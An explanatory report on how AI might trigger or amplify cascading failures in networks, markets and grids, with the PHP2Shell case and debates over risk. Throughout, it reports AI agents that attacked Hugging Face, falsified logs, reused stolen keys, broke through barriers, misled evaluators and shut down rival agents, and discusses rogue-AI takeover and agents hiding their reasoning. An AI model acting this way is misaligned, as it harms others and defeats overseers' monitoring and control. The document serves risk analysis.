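The numbers allow a rough version of the attribution test for patches in general. If every fix in Microsoft's November release had the same small chance of causing an outage, 95 per cent of the total risk would come from the 1,172 fixes above the previous year's number. If AI also accounts for most of Microsoft's increase, it would then be an indirect cause of most outages from the release. This probably exaggerates AI's role, because Microsoft combines many fixes in one update, so an organisation may install about as many updates as before, each with more changes.

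Patches also prevent outages. Of the more than 100,000 flaws published in 2026, Bressers counted 1,363 that attackers were known to have used, or about 1.4 per cent. If an organisation could identify these in advance, it could take longer to test most other patches, but often it can't identify them. If it waits, it may suffer an attack worse than the outage it was trying to avoid. Counting only the outages that follow patches makes AI's search for flaws look more harmful than it is, because the attacks that patches prevent are hard to count.

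### Records that could settle a dispute

The evidence that investigators need depends on what they suspect the AI did.

| Suspected role of AI | Useful records |
|---|---|
| An agent took a harmful action | Every command the agent gave, the tools it used and any human approval |
| AI wrote the faulty code | The code's version history, reviews and test results |
| AI found a flaw, and the patch caused the outage | The original report of the flaw, the purpose of the patch and the time spent testing it |
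| AI overloaded a network or a grid | Traffic or electricity use by each service in the minutes before the failure |
| An attacker used AI | Login and network records, and the AI provider's record of the session |

Agents make some of this evidence less reliable. The Five Eyes agencies say that if an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the agent's actions can look legitimate in the logs. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, combining the records of what agents send one another, and preventing agents from changing their own logs. The last precaution matters because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records during the July incident.

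Replaying an outage once may not show whether an AI agent caused it, because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. Investigators would have to replay it many times, both with the agent and with a conventional program in its place. If the agent caused the failure in 30 of 100 runs and the program did so in 29, using an agent made little difference. If the program never caused it, the evidence that the agent was responsible would be much stronger.

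The most useful records for the ground stop are the network logs of 13 November and the router's configuration. Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had not yet handed over the logs. The company replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had begun reviewing the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Time-stamped logs could show whether the flood began with the router and whether traffic from SMART had increased beforehand.

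For Microsoft, the most useful record would be the history of the July fix, including who or what wrote it and how the company found the problem it was meant to solve.

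## How cascades are stopped

If a problem doubles every hour, one case becomes 64 after 6 hours, 4,096 after 12 and about 17 million after 24, until it runs out of targets. The number of cases when somebody finally stops it is

2^(D/T)

where D is the delay before the stop takes effect and T is the doubling time. Only the ratio of the two matters, so doubling T helps exactly as much as halving D.

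| Hours before the stop | Cases if they double every hour | Cases if they double every two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 24 | about 17 million | 4,096 |

Slowing the spread can be easier than detecting it sooner. Limiting how many new connections each machine can open slows a cascade even before anyone notices a problem. It can also lower the branching ratio, because each infected machine makes fewer attempts to infect others before defenders clean it.

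### Trading halts

US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies from 3:25 pm until the market closes. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

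A halt interrupts the loop between falling prices and automatic selling, and gives people time to check the news and decide whether to buy. Even the five-second pause in the Flash Crash was enough for E-mini prices to steady. But a halt doesn't remove a good reason to sell. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on two of them the index closed well below the level at which trading had stopped.

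Halts also prevent people from selling when they need cash, and the fear of this can make them sell earlier. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The thresholds were so close together that traders had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the market closed. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

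### Retry limits

Computers can cause a similar rush when they all try to reconnect to a failing service. If a fraction f of attempts fail and every computer keeps trying until it succeeds, the service receives 1/(1 − f) attempts for each original request, the same formula as for branching. The load doubles when half of attempts fail and rises tenfold when nine in ten fail. This extra load makes more attempts fail.

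Engineers program each computer to wait longer before retrying after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight. They add a random delay so that the computers don't all retry at the same moment. They can also cap retries at, say, 10 per cent of normal traffic. The drawback is that some users wait longer than necessary or see an error when one more attempt would have worked.

These limits work only if the computers sending the requests follow them. The agents in Anthropic's experiment wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. So a service also needs to reject requests it can't handle, especially while it restarts, as the repeated failures of Microsoft's gateways showed.

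### Spare capacity, islands and second suppliers

A service that runs in n equal data centres can survive the loss of one if each normally uses no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity. With two data centres the limit is 50 per cent, so the company pays for twice the capacity it needs. With five the limit is 80 per cent, and it pays for a quarter more than it needs. The spare capacity does not protect against a fault that all the data centres share, such as the bug in Microsoft's gateways.

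Operators can also split a failing power grid into islands, sections with no electrical connection between them, so that a failure in one can't spread to the others. Each island then has to balance its own supply and demand within seconds. If an island generates 900 megawatts and uses 1,000, it has to cut off customers using 100, or its generators will disconnect to avoid damage.

On 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. Other lines overloaded and disconnected, splitting Europe's grid into three sections. The western section was short of about 9,000 megawatts, and automatic devices cut off more than 15 million households to keep the rest supplied. Operators reconnected the three sections in under 40 minutes. The split was unplanned, and one safeguard made the shortage worse by automatically disconnecting many wind turbines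 when the frequency fell.

An organisation with a second supplier can switch to it when the first one fails, but it has to pay for both and train staff to use both. The second supplier also needs enough capacity to serve everyone who switches at once, and it may have the same fault as the first.

### Staged updates

A company can send an update to a small group of machines first and continue only if those machines keep working. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and a group of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. Almost any first group would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty update, but the bug in Microsoft's fix of July 2026 went undetected during a gradual release because it appeared only under particular loads.

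Staging takes time, which is dangerous when the update closes a security flaw. One compromise is to install a safeguard everywhere but let it only observe at first. In *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell*, Chik describes how the internet company Akamai did this with a filter against attacks on the programming language PHP. At first, the filter only raised alerts. Akamai checked and adjusted it, then switched it to blocking in less than four hours.

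### Withdrawing an agent's access

An organisation can stop an AI agent by cutting off its computing power or by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. Cutting off computing power requires control of the machine the agent runs on. Revoking credentials works wherever the agent is, but the organisation has to find every credential the agent holds.

Recent break-ins by people show how hard that is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start* describes an attack on Zeabur, a company that runs other firms' software. The attacker used administrator credentials that Zeabur had failed to replace after an earlier incident. During the clean-up, Zeabur replaced another key, but a scheduled backup saved the new one where the attacker could read it. An intruder may also stay logged in after a password change, because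 the browser holds a separate token. The same kind of lapse let OpenAI's agents reuse a stolen key six days after the theft.

Replacing every credential is slow, and it breaks programs that rely on the old ones. Credentials that expire after an hour reduce the need to find each one, but programs then depend on the system that renews them. A similar dependency prolonged Amazon's outage of October 2025, when server leases lapsed.

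### People who are too slow and machines that are too quick

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four ways to divide control of critical infrastructure between people and AI. People can approve each important action, supervise and intervene when necessary, set only the goals and limits, or leave routine operation to the AI. Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI balance a power grid within milliseconds, because no person can act that fast, but would require human approval for decisions where a mistake could do great harm, such as how to restore service after a failure. They did not test this proposal on a working system.

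Approval also becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If 100 agents each propose ten actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to check one, each hour of their work requires more than 33 hours of checking. The organisation must hire dozens of reviewers, slow its agents down or let most actions through. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), 70 per cent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

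Supervision without approval is faster, but only if the supervisor notices the problem. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information worsen people's judgement during a crisis.

An automatic stop avoids these delays, but it can cause an outage by acting when nothing is wrong. A program that checks a service once a minute and wrongly detects a disaster once in every 100,000 checks will shut the service down about five times a year. If a real disaster happens once every ten years, there will be roughly 50 false stops for each justified one. That may be acceptable if each stop pauses trading for five seconds, but not if it cuts off a hospital's power.

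Even a justified stop is disruptive, as the FAA's ground stop of November 2026 was, and it can shift the problem to other systems. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional failure at one large internet provider in 2028. Companies' AI agents respond by renting servers from other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the sudden demand for an attack and lock customers out. Some companies switch to their own servers, and the jump in electricity use leads the power utilities' agents to impose blackouts. The story can't show how likely such a chain is. But each agent does something reasonable for its own company, so testing each company's safeguards separately might not reveal the danger.

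### The race to repair PHP

In October 2026, organisations had to repair a large part of the web while attackers were already trying to break in. About 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, which had two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) explains both. If PHP ran out of memory while setting up a visitor's request, its clean-up could treat half-finished data as valid. PHP could also keep data from one request after freeing the memory behind it, then use that data in a later request.

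A developer had noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had only one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

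On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to use the problem to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, Calif had used an AI model, but a person decided where to look.

The Foundation planned to let the largest web hosts install the fix before publishing it on 22 October, but details began to leak, so it moved the release a day earlier. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the timeline in Coordinated Universal Time.

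| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers start circulating online. |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working. |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly records the first scanning tool named after the flaws. |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix, which attackers can study. |
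| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the fix. |

Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt against one of its decoy systems on 17 October, four days before disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total later reached millions. These figures count attempts rather than infections, so they don't show that break-ins grew at the same rate.

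Many organisations chose to disconnect. The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately, and that Finland temporarily closed its government's public web services. Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* lists the Port of Rotterdam and Dutch hospital websites among those affected. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down many supporting services while trying to keep its wikis running, according to its *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia tools and services* (2026). Some of those services couldn't return until the volunteers who ran them made changes. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the website that carried its security guidance.

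Repairs were slower than the attacks. About a week after the release, the internet-monitoring company Censys counted about 11.2 million PHP services that reported a fixed version and 32.5 million that reported a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). More than 60 million didn't report a version. Organisations updated about 4.3 million services a day on 22 and 23 October, then far fewer. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix on 19 November. The counts of unfixed servers probably include some safe ones, because suppliers often repair an old version without changing its number.

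Yet the feared wave of break-ins didn't come. According to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a researcher's decoy servers had recorded 35 successful attacks by 26 October, but their settings made them unusually easy targets, and nobody had reported mass exploitation. The first confirmed victims came to light soon afterwards. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes attackers who combined the PHP flaws with another bug to take over 25 servers, mostly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

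Fast repair can't be the whole explanation, since so many servers remained vulnerable. The attack was difficult because it required details of how the target's copy of PHP arranged its memory, which an outsider could rarely learn without crashing the program. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) also credits the early fixes at large hosts, and luck. The shutdowns may have helped, but there is no good way to count the attacks they prevented. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, because one form of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without installing anything. An attacker could still use those passwords after PHP was updated.

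### AI as a stabiliser

AI can help prevent cascades by finding faults before they cause failures. It helped researchers find the PHP flaws, which had been in the software for more than a decade, and the developers had ten weeks to prepare a fix before details leaked. If defenders keep finding flaws first, each fix protects everyone who installs it, and the number of old flaws should fall. AI can also find physical faults. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones and robots that inspect transmission towers, pipelines and offshore wind farms so that engineers can make repairs before something breaks. If an intrusion is already under way, AI can help catch it, as Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring shows.

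The main limit is that finding a flaw is now much easier than fixing it. According to @IT, PHP's security team had published 15 flaws since July and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that AI helps the team check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. If AI finds ten real flaws a week and a team can fix six, the backlog grows by about 200 a year. More people then know about each unfixed flaw and could leak it.

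There may also be many old flaws. Less than a month after the emergency, a single PHP release fixed 18 numbered flaws, several critical, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Fixes also don't protect machines that never receive them, and Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions whose normal support had ended.

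Attackers can use AI as well. The security company Wiz, which also found the PHP flaws, said AI models let its team build working attacks on several applications within hours. But Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the attack programs in circulation had clearly been generated with AI by people who didn't know enough to make them work. These failures help defenders, but that advantage may shrink as models improve.

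AI is also likely to be more useful before a cascade than during one. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that it handles the ordinary variation in its training data well but performs poorly in a crisis unlike anything in that data. Its benefit to networks therefore depends heavily on whether organisations can test and install repairs as quickly as AI finds problems, which most could not do in the case of PHP.

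### Last resorts

Ordinary safeguards depend on someone still controlling enough of the network to use them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, considers what options might remain if a rogue AI had spread across the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat. It examines three: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue AI.

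Electromagnetic pulses, a complete internet shutdown and AI tools that pursue a rogue AI are all unreliable solutions, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the study. A pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation and would damage electronics that people need, including those in power grids and hospitals. A complete internet shutdown would be nearly impossible because the internet consists of many separate networks with no central switch. The attempt would devastate economies and interrupt payments, deliveries and the communications that governments would need to organise a recovery. AI tools seem less destructive, but to pursue a rogue AI everywhere they would need access to an enormous number of other people's machines. They could then break those machines or become hard to control themselves.

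The PHP shutdowns were a very mild version of this trade-off. Organisations chose which services to disconnect, most of the internet kept working, and they could reconnect once they had installed a fix. After a global shutdown, governments would also have to decide when it was safe to reconnect, with no easy way to check whether a copy of the AI had survived on a switched-off machine.

RAND has also studied how governments might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends earlier measures, including stronger safety cultures and systems designed to be secure from the start.

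## Arguments for and against treating AI as a source of shocks

An AI system can start a disturbance, enlarge one that began elsewhere, weaken a network beforehand or absorb part of the damage. People who disagree about whether AI could cause sudden, far-reaching failures often have different roles in mind. Asking what would have happened without the AI helps to distinguish these roles.

| Role | What would happen without the AI | Example |
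|---|---|---|
| Source | No disturbance | OpenAI's agents overload a shared download service |
| Amplifier | A smaller disturbance | Trading agents sell because prices are already falling |
| Stressor | The same disturbance, in a network with more room to cope | Data centres take up a grid's spare capacity |
| Absorber | A larger disturbance | A trading agent buys while others are selling |

The same software can absorb shocks at one time and amplify them at another. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains why in a textbook chapter on finance (Danielsson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). When bad news arrives, a bank can either "run", by selling assets and withdrawing funding, or stay. Running is the right decision if a crisis follows, and staying is right otherwise, but whether a crisis follows depends partly on what the other banks decide.

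Suppose running costs a bank $2 million. Staying costs nothing if the other banks stay, but $20 million if they run. The bank should run if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the others will. If it expects the central bank to help in time to halve the loss from staying, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. Software that made this calculation perfectly would stay if it put the chance at 8 per cent, which would calm the market. At 12 per cent, if it expected no help, it would run and worsen the panic.

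A bank that is slow to sell in a crisis can lose heavily. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Danielsson expects AI to make banks more likely to run, because official help moves at human speed and there is little reason for the software to rely on it. In the game-theoretic model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024), AI also makes crises faster and more severe, and how likely they are depends on how effective the authorities are. The model explains how this could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often banks' software will face the choice of whether to run.

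### Whether "shock" is the right word

One objection is that "shock" suggests something from outside the system, whereas AI that already trades shares or manages a bank's cash is part of the system it might disrupt. *We shouldn’t be comparing the coronavirus crisis to 2008* (World Economic Forum, 2020), by Danielsson and others, compares outside risk to an asteroid, which people do nothing to cause.

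In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the term "endogenous risk" for shocks that a system generates and amplifies itself. This risk appears when people's reactions to their surroundings change those surroundings.

Their main example is the Millennium Bridge in London. When it opened on 10 June 2000, thousands of people walked onto it, and within moments it swayed so violently that some clung to the rails. Each step pushes slightly sideways, but in a crowd these pushes normally cancel out. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they will all fall into step is practically zero. But the people on the bridge weren't walking independently, because when it moved, they all shifted their stance at once to keep their balance. This pushed the bridge further, so they shifted again. With enough people on it, a gust of wind was bound to start this process eventually.

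Tests later put the bridge's critical number at 156 people. Up to that point, each extra person barely increased the movement, but ten more made it grow sharply. An LSE article notes that the bridge appeared most stable with 155 people on it.

The objection is therefore useful in choosing a repair. The bridge was repaired with dampers, which absorb movement whatever starts it. An engineer who blamed the gust would instead try to shelter the bridge from the wind, and the next small push would make it sway again.

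The stock market crash of October 1987 followed the same pattern. Many funds used "portfolio insurance", which meant selling shares by formula as prices fell to limit their losses. Formal programmes covered an estimated $100 billion, only around 3 per cent of the market's value. Share prices fell by around 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, and the formulas called for about $12 billion of sales. The funds had sold only about $4 billion when the market opened on Monday, leaving about $8 billion still to sell. Danielsson and Shin say these methods treat the market like roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel, when it is closer to poker.

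AI can still be called a source of shocks if the word includes sudden events that start inside a system. Whether an event starts inside the system depends on where one draws the boundary. The agents of July 2026 came from inside OpenAI's own test, but to Hugging Face they were intruders from outside.

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) proposes focusing entirely on the conditions behind a failure instead of the final event. For example, competition may push a company to release an unsafe model before testing it properly. This is a good way to find causes that an accident report would miss. But almost any failure has background causes of this kind, so the approach is less useful for predicting which network will fail next.

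Being part of the system also makes AI harder to switch off. A stock exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes with limited side effects. Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that banks can't pause AI they depend on in the same way, and that turning it off might cause more disruption than leaving it on. If a bank's AI decides when to move cash between accounts, stopping it to slow a panic could also delay payments.

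### The case for

Ordinary programs already cause large outages, so the case for singling out AI depends on what it adds.

First, an AI agent can do things that nobody told it to do. Danielsson calls the July incident the first known case of AI carrying out a real-world attack without a person directing it. Whoever writes a worm has to decide that it should attack, but OpenAI's staff had made no such decision. An operator therefore can't list an agent's possible failures just by reading its instructions.

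The best reply is that an operator doesn't need such a list. Danielsson attributes the agents' autonomy to the whole system of model, tools, data and permissions. An agent without permission to restart a power station can't restart it by mistake, whatever it is trying to do. Limiting permissions works only as far as the barriers hold, and the July agents got through theirs by finding unknown flaws. It also has a greater downside where the agent needs wide permissions to be useful.

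Danielsson also expects AI to shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Sceptics can answer that markets have coped with greater changes in speed. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 cut the delay in news between London and New York from about ten days to almost nothing, and today's high-frequency trading programs are far faster than any language model. But people still decided what to do with the news that came by telegraph. AI agents could speed up the decision itself, including some decisions that used to wait for a meeting, such as whether to stop lending to another bank, while the officials who respond would still have to meet.

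AI can also reach many sectors at once, because the same general-purpose model, unlike a trading program, can work in a hospital, a bank and a power company. Danielsson expects most institutions, including the authorities that supervise them, to rely on the same few models. A supervisor that uses the same model as the banks may then miss the same danger, and its agreement with them will look like independent confirmation.

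However, organizations that use the same model won't necessarily experience the same failures. A hospital and a bank give their agents different data, instructions and permissions, so a flaw that appears only when the model reads bond prices won't affect the hospital. Using one model across sectors is most dangerous when its provider goes offline or an attacker finds a prompt that works on every copy.

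Finally, the models are improving quickly. In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation into how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. If that pace continues, tests of what agents could do in mid-2026 will soon be out of date.

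A benchmark score doesn't measure danger, though. Better models also help defenders, and more capable agents don't always behave worse, as Mythos 5's truces in Anthropic's experiment with rival agents showed.

In lectures given in November, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks the July incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that the main differences were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

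Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers say they have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the July agents acted of their own volition. This objection matters much less for a cascade than for a takeover, which would need agents to hold on to a hostile aim for a long time. Pedestrians made the Millennium Bridge sway without meaning to, and the same article acknowledges that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

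### Manheim's fragile world

Unlike the arguments so far, which are about what triggers a shock, David Manheim's are about why even a modest shock might do enormous damage to the society it hits.

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim suggests that civilisation could collapse without one, because each useful invention depends on earlier ones and companies prefer efficiency to spare capacity. If this continues indefinitely, he proposes, the chance of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty.

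In his simplest model, a system needs every one of its N parts, which fail independently. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a system that needs all ten of its parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one that needs a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. Manheim uses farming as an example. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers. If a dairy farm has stopped keeping paper records and its software supplier goes offline, the farmer may not know how much feed is left or what to order.

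Companies often don't know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought from it.

They also have too little reason to fix such weaknesses. Suppose a company worth $1 billion would cause $9 billion of damage to others if it collapsed. A safeguard that cuts the chance of collapse by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the company but $100 million to everyone together. If it costs $50 million, the company won't buy it.

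Manheim adds that moderate spending on safety can make matters worse, because if failures become rare without disappearing, companies have more time to build on a weak foundation before it fails. Something similar happened before the 1998 financial crisis. According to Danielsson and Shin, calm markets encouraged traders who had copied the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management to borrow more, which left them more exposed when prices turned.

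AI comes into the argument mainly through automation. People have often made up for fragile machines by improvising, and Manheim expects competition to push people out of this role. An agent that replaces a hospital's booking staff may work well for so many years that nobody remembers how to run the hospital without it.

The best reply is that engineers can add backups. The 63 per cent figure assumes that the whole system fails if any one part fails. If each of the hundred parts has an independent backup with the same failure rate, the chance of losing both a part and its backup is 0.01 per cent, and the chance that the whole system fails drops to about 1 per cent. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are not fragile in this way, because their designers planned for faults, but he thinks such planning covers only the faults that engineers expect. Backups that share a supplier are also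 much less useful than this calculation implies.

The claim of "certainty" is weaker than it sounds, because even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years. The important factor is how fast the risk grows, and the paper gives no rate. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical.

He says his hypothesis would fail if new technology favoured robustness over efficiency in every critical sector, if resources became so plentiful that robustness was easy to provide, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find. AI could help find such weaknesses, but finding software flaws makes a network more robust only if people also fix them.

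### The case against

Nobody has traced a society-wide cascade to an autonomous AI. The July incident stayed within a few technology companies, and the outages of November 2026 had ordinary causes. Danielsson, who worries about AI more than most economists, lists "a runaway algorithm or a trading outage" among problems that matter but are not systemic. He also says firms and infrastructure operators contain most cyber attacks.

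The record is short, however. If widespread use of agents caused such a cascade once every five years on average, there would still be a 67 per cent chance of seeing none in two years. Two years without a cascade is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is absent.

Each attack that a bank survives makes attacks of that size look manageable, but Danielsson argues that the same attack could be far worse during a financial crisis. The bank's emergency staff would already be busy finding money, and so would the officials who might help. Other banks could take a late payment as a sign that the bank was insolvent rather than that its computers were down. Danielsson calls this combination of an attack and a crisis a "double coincidence", and gives 16 March 2020 and 1 October 2008 as days when an attack would have made a crisis worse.

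One argument against treating AI as a source of shocks is that a runaway process can't plan ahead and wait for a day when markets are under severe stress, as a hostile government can. If one day in a hundred is like that, a fault at a random time has only a 1 per cent chance of falling on such a day. But agents that respond to falling prices or overloaded servers are busiest when a system is under stress, so their faults may occur at bad moments even if nobody plans the timing.

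Sceptics also point out that ordinary faults are enough to cause large outages. The Breakthrough Journal article argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary precautions are readily available. On this view, a government with a limited budget should pay for spare capacity and tested backups before it worries about rogue agents.

This is good advice about where to start, but the existence of other causes of failure doesn't show that AI adds no risk. Danielsson is close to the sceptics here, because he thinks AI amplifies familiar weaknesses rather than replacing them. The sceptics and those who see AI as a source of shocks could agree on most of the spending, but they would still disagree about precautions that make sense only for agents, such as limiting how they communicate with one another.

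The last objection is that agents depend on the networks they would damage. An agent needs electricity, computers and a connection, so it would stop working in the collapse it caused. An agent with long-term plans would have good reason to keep those networks running.

But that restraint requires foresight, which a runaway process may lack. The Morris worm made the machines it ran on unusable. OpenAI's agents disabled the service they were using to exchange messages. The damage can also outlast its cause. If an agent corrupts a hospital's records and then crashes, the records remain corrupted.

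### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect gradual change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. A model's abilities can improve suddenly, but organisations need years to adopt it because they have to redesign work, train people and satisfy regulators. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them.

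Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and a company is unlikely to put an agent that has repeatedly misunderstood smaller jobs in charge of something important. On this view, most failures would come early, while the stakes were low, and people would learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more trust in audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs than in making the models perfectly safe.

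Parts of the economy have moved faster than this suggests, as the Robinhood accounts for AI traders show. A more serious problem is that an organisation slow to introduce its own agents is still exposed to agents that other people run. Hugging Face, for example, had not adopted the agents that broke into it in July.

After the incident, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, where they look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. The safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, which means getting AI to pursue what people intend, and they expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

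Kapoor and Narayanan don't play down what happened. They mention other cases that came to light in September, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. That attack was closer to a cascade than the theft of information from Hugging Face was. Programmers build products from code in such repositories, often with tools that download it automatically, so one malicious file can reach many companies that have never used an AI agent.

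An advantage of ordinary security is that it doesn't require an explanation of the agent's behaviour. A power company can refuse an agent access to its switches whether the danger is a bug, a hacker or misalignment. But some of that security consists of watching what agents do, and the safety researchers are right that this gets harder if agents learn to hide their actions.

### Gradual harm

Others worry that the search for a dramatic event distracts from slower and possibly greater damage. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, summarises the argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that a company that doesn't automate becomes uncompetitive, and a country that doesn't adopt AI loses influence. Each step makes the next more attractive and turning back more difficult. Changes in the economy then affect politics and culture, which affect the economy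 in turn. People could lose the ability to steer their society even if every AI system worked as its makers intended.

A circuit breaker would be useless against this, because there is no sudden movement to detect.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down a society's resilience until a moderate event causes collapse. AI is then mainly a stressor, and the shock that triggers the collapse might be a drought or a bank failure.

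An obvious objection is that slow harm leaves time to notice and correct it. Defenders of the argument answer that people may notice only after they depend on AI too much to turn back. That is possible, but it makes the argument hard to test, especially since, as CeSIA acknowledges, there is no clear line between helpful influence and dangerous dependence.

Dependence on AI could be partly measured without agreeing on the future of society. A hospital could work without its AI systems for one day a year and count the patients it treats. If that number fell from 80 per cent of normal to 40 per cent over five years, the hospital's dependence would have grown.

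For network failures, the gradual and sudden accounts are compatible. The crowd on the Millennium Bridge built up slowly, and the swaying began within moments. Danielsson likewise thinks the weaknesses behind a financial crisis take years to develop. The disagreement is about what deserves attention first, because the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without any crash.

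### What the estimates measure

The most careful risk assessments concern particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) reports that the rating in February was "very low" and links the increase to tests in which Mythos 5 misled evaluators and shut down competing agents.

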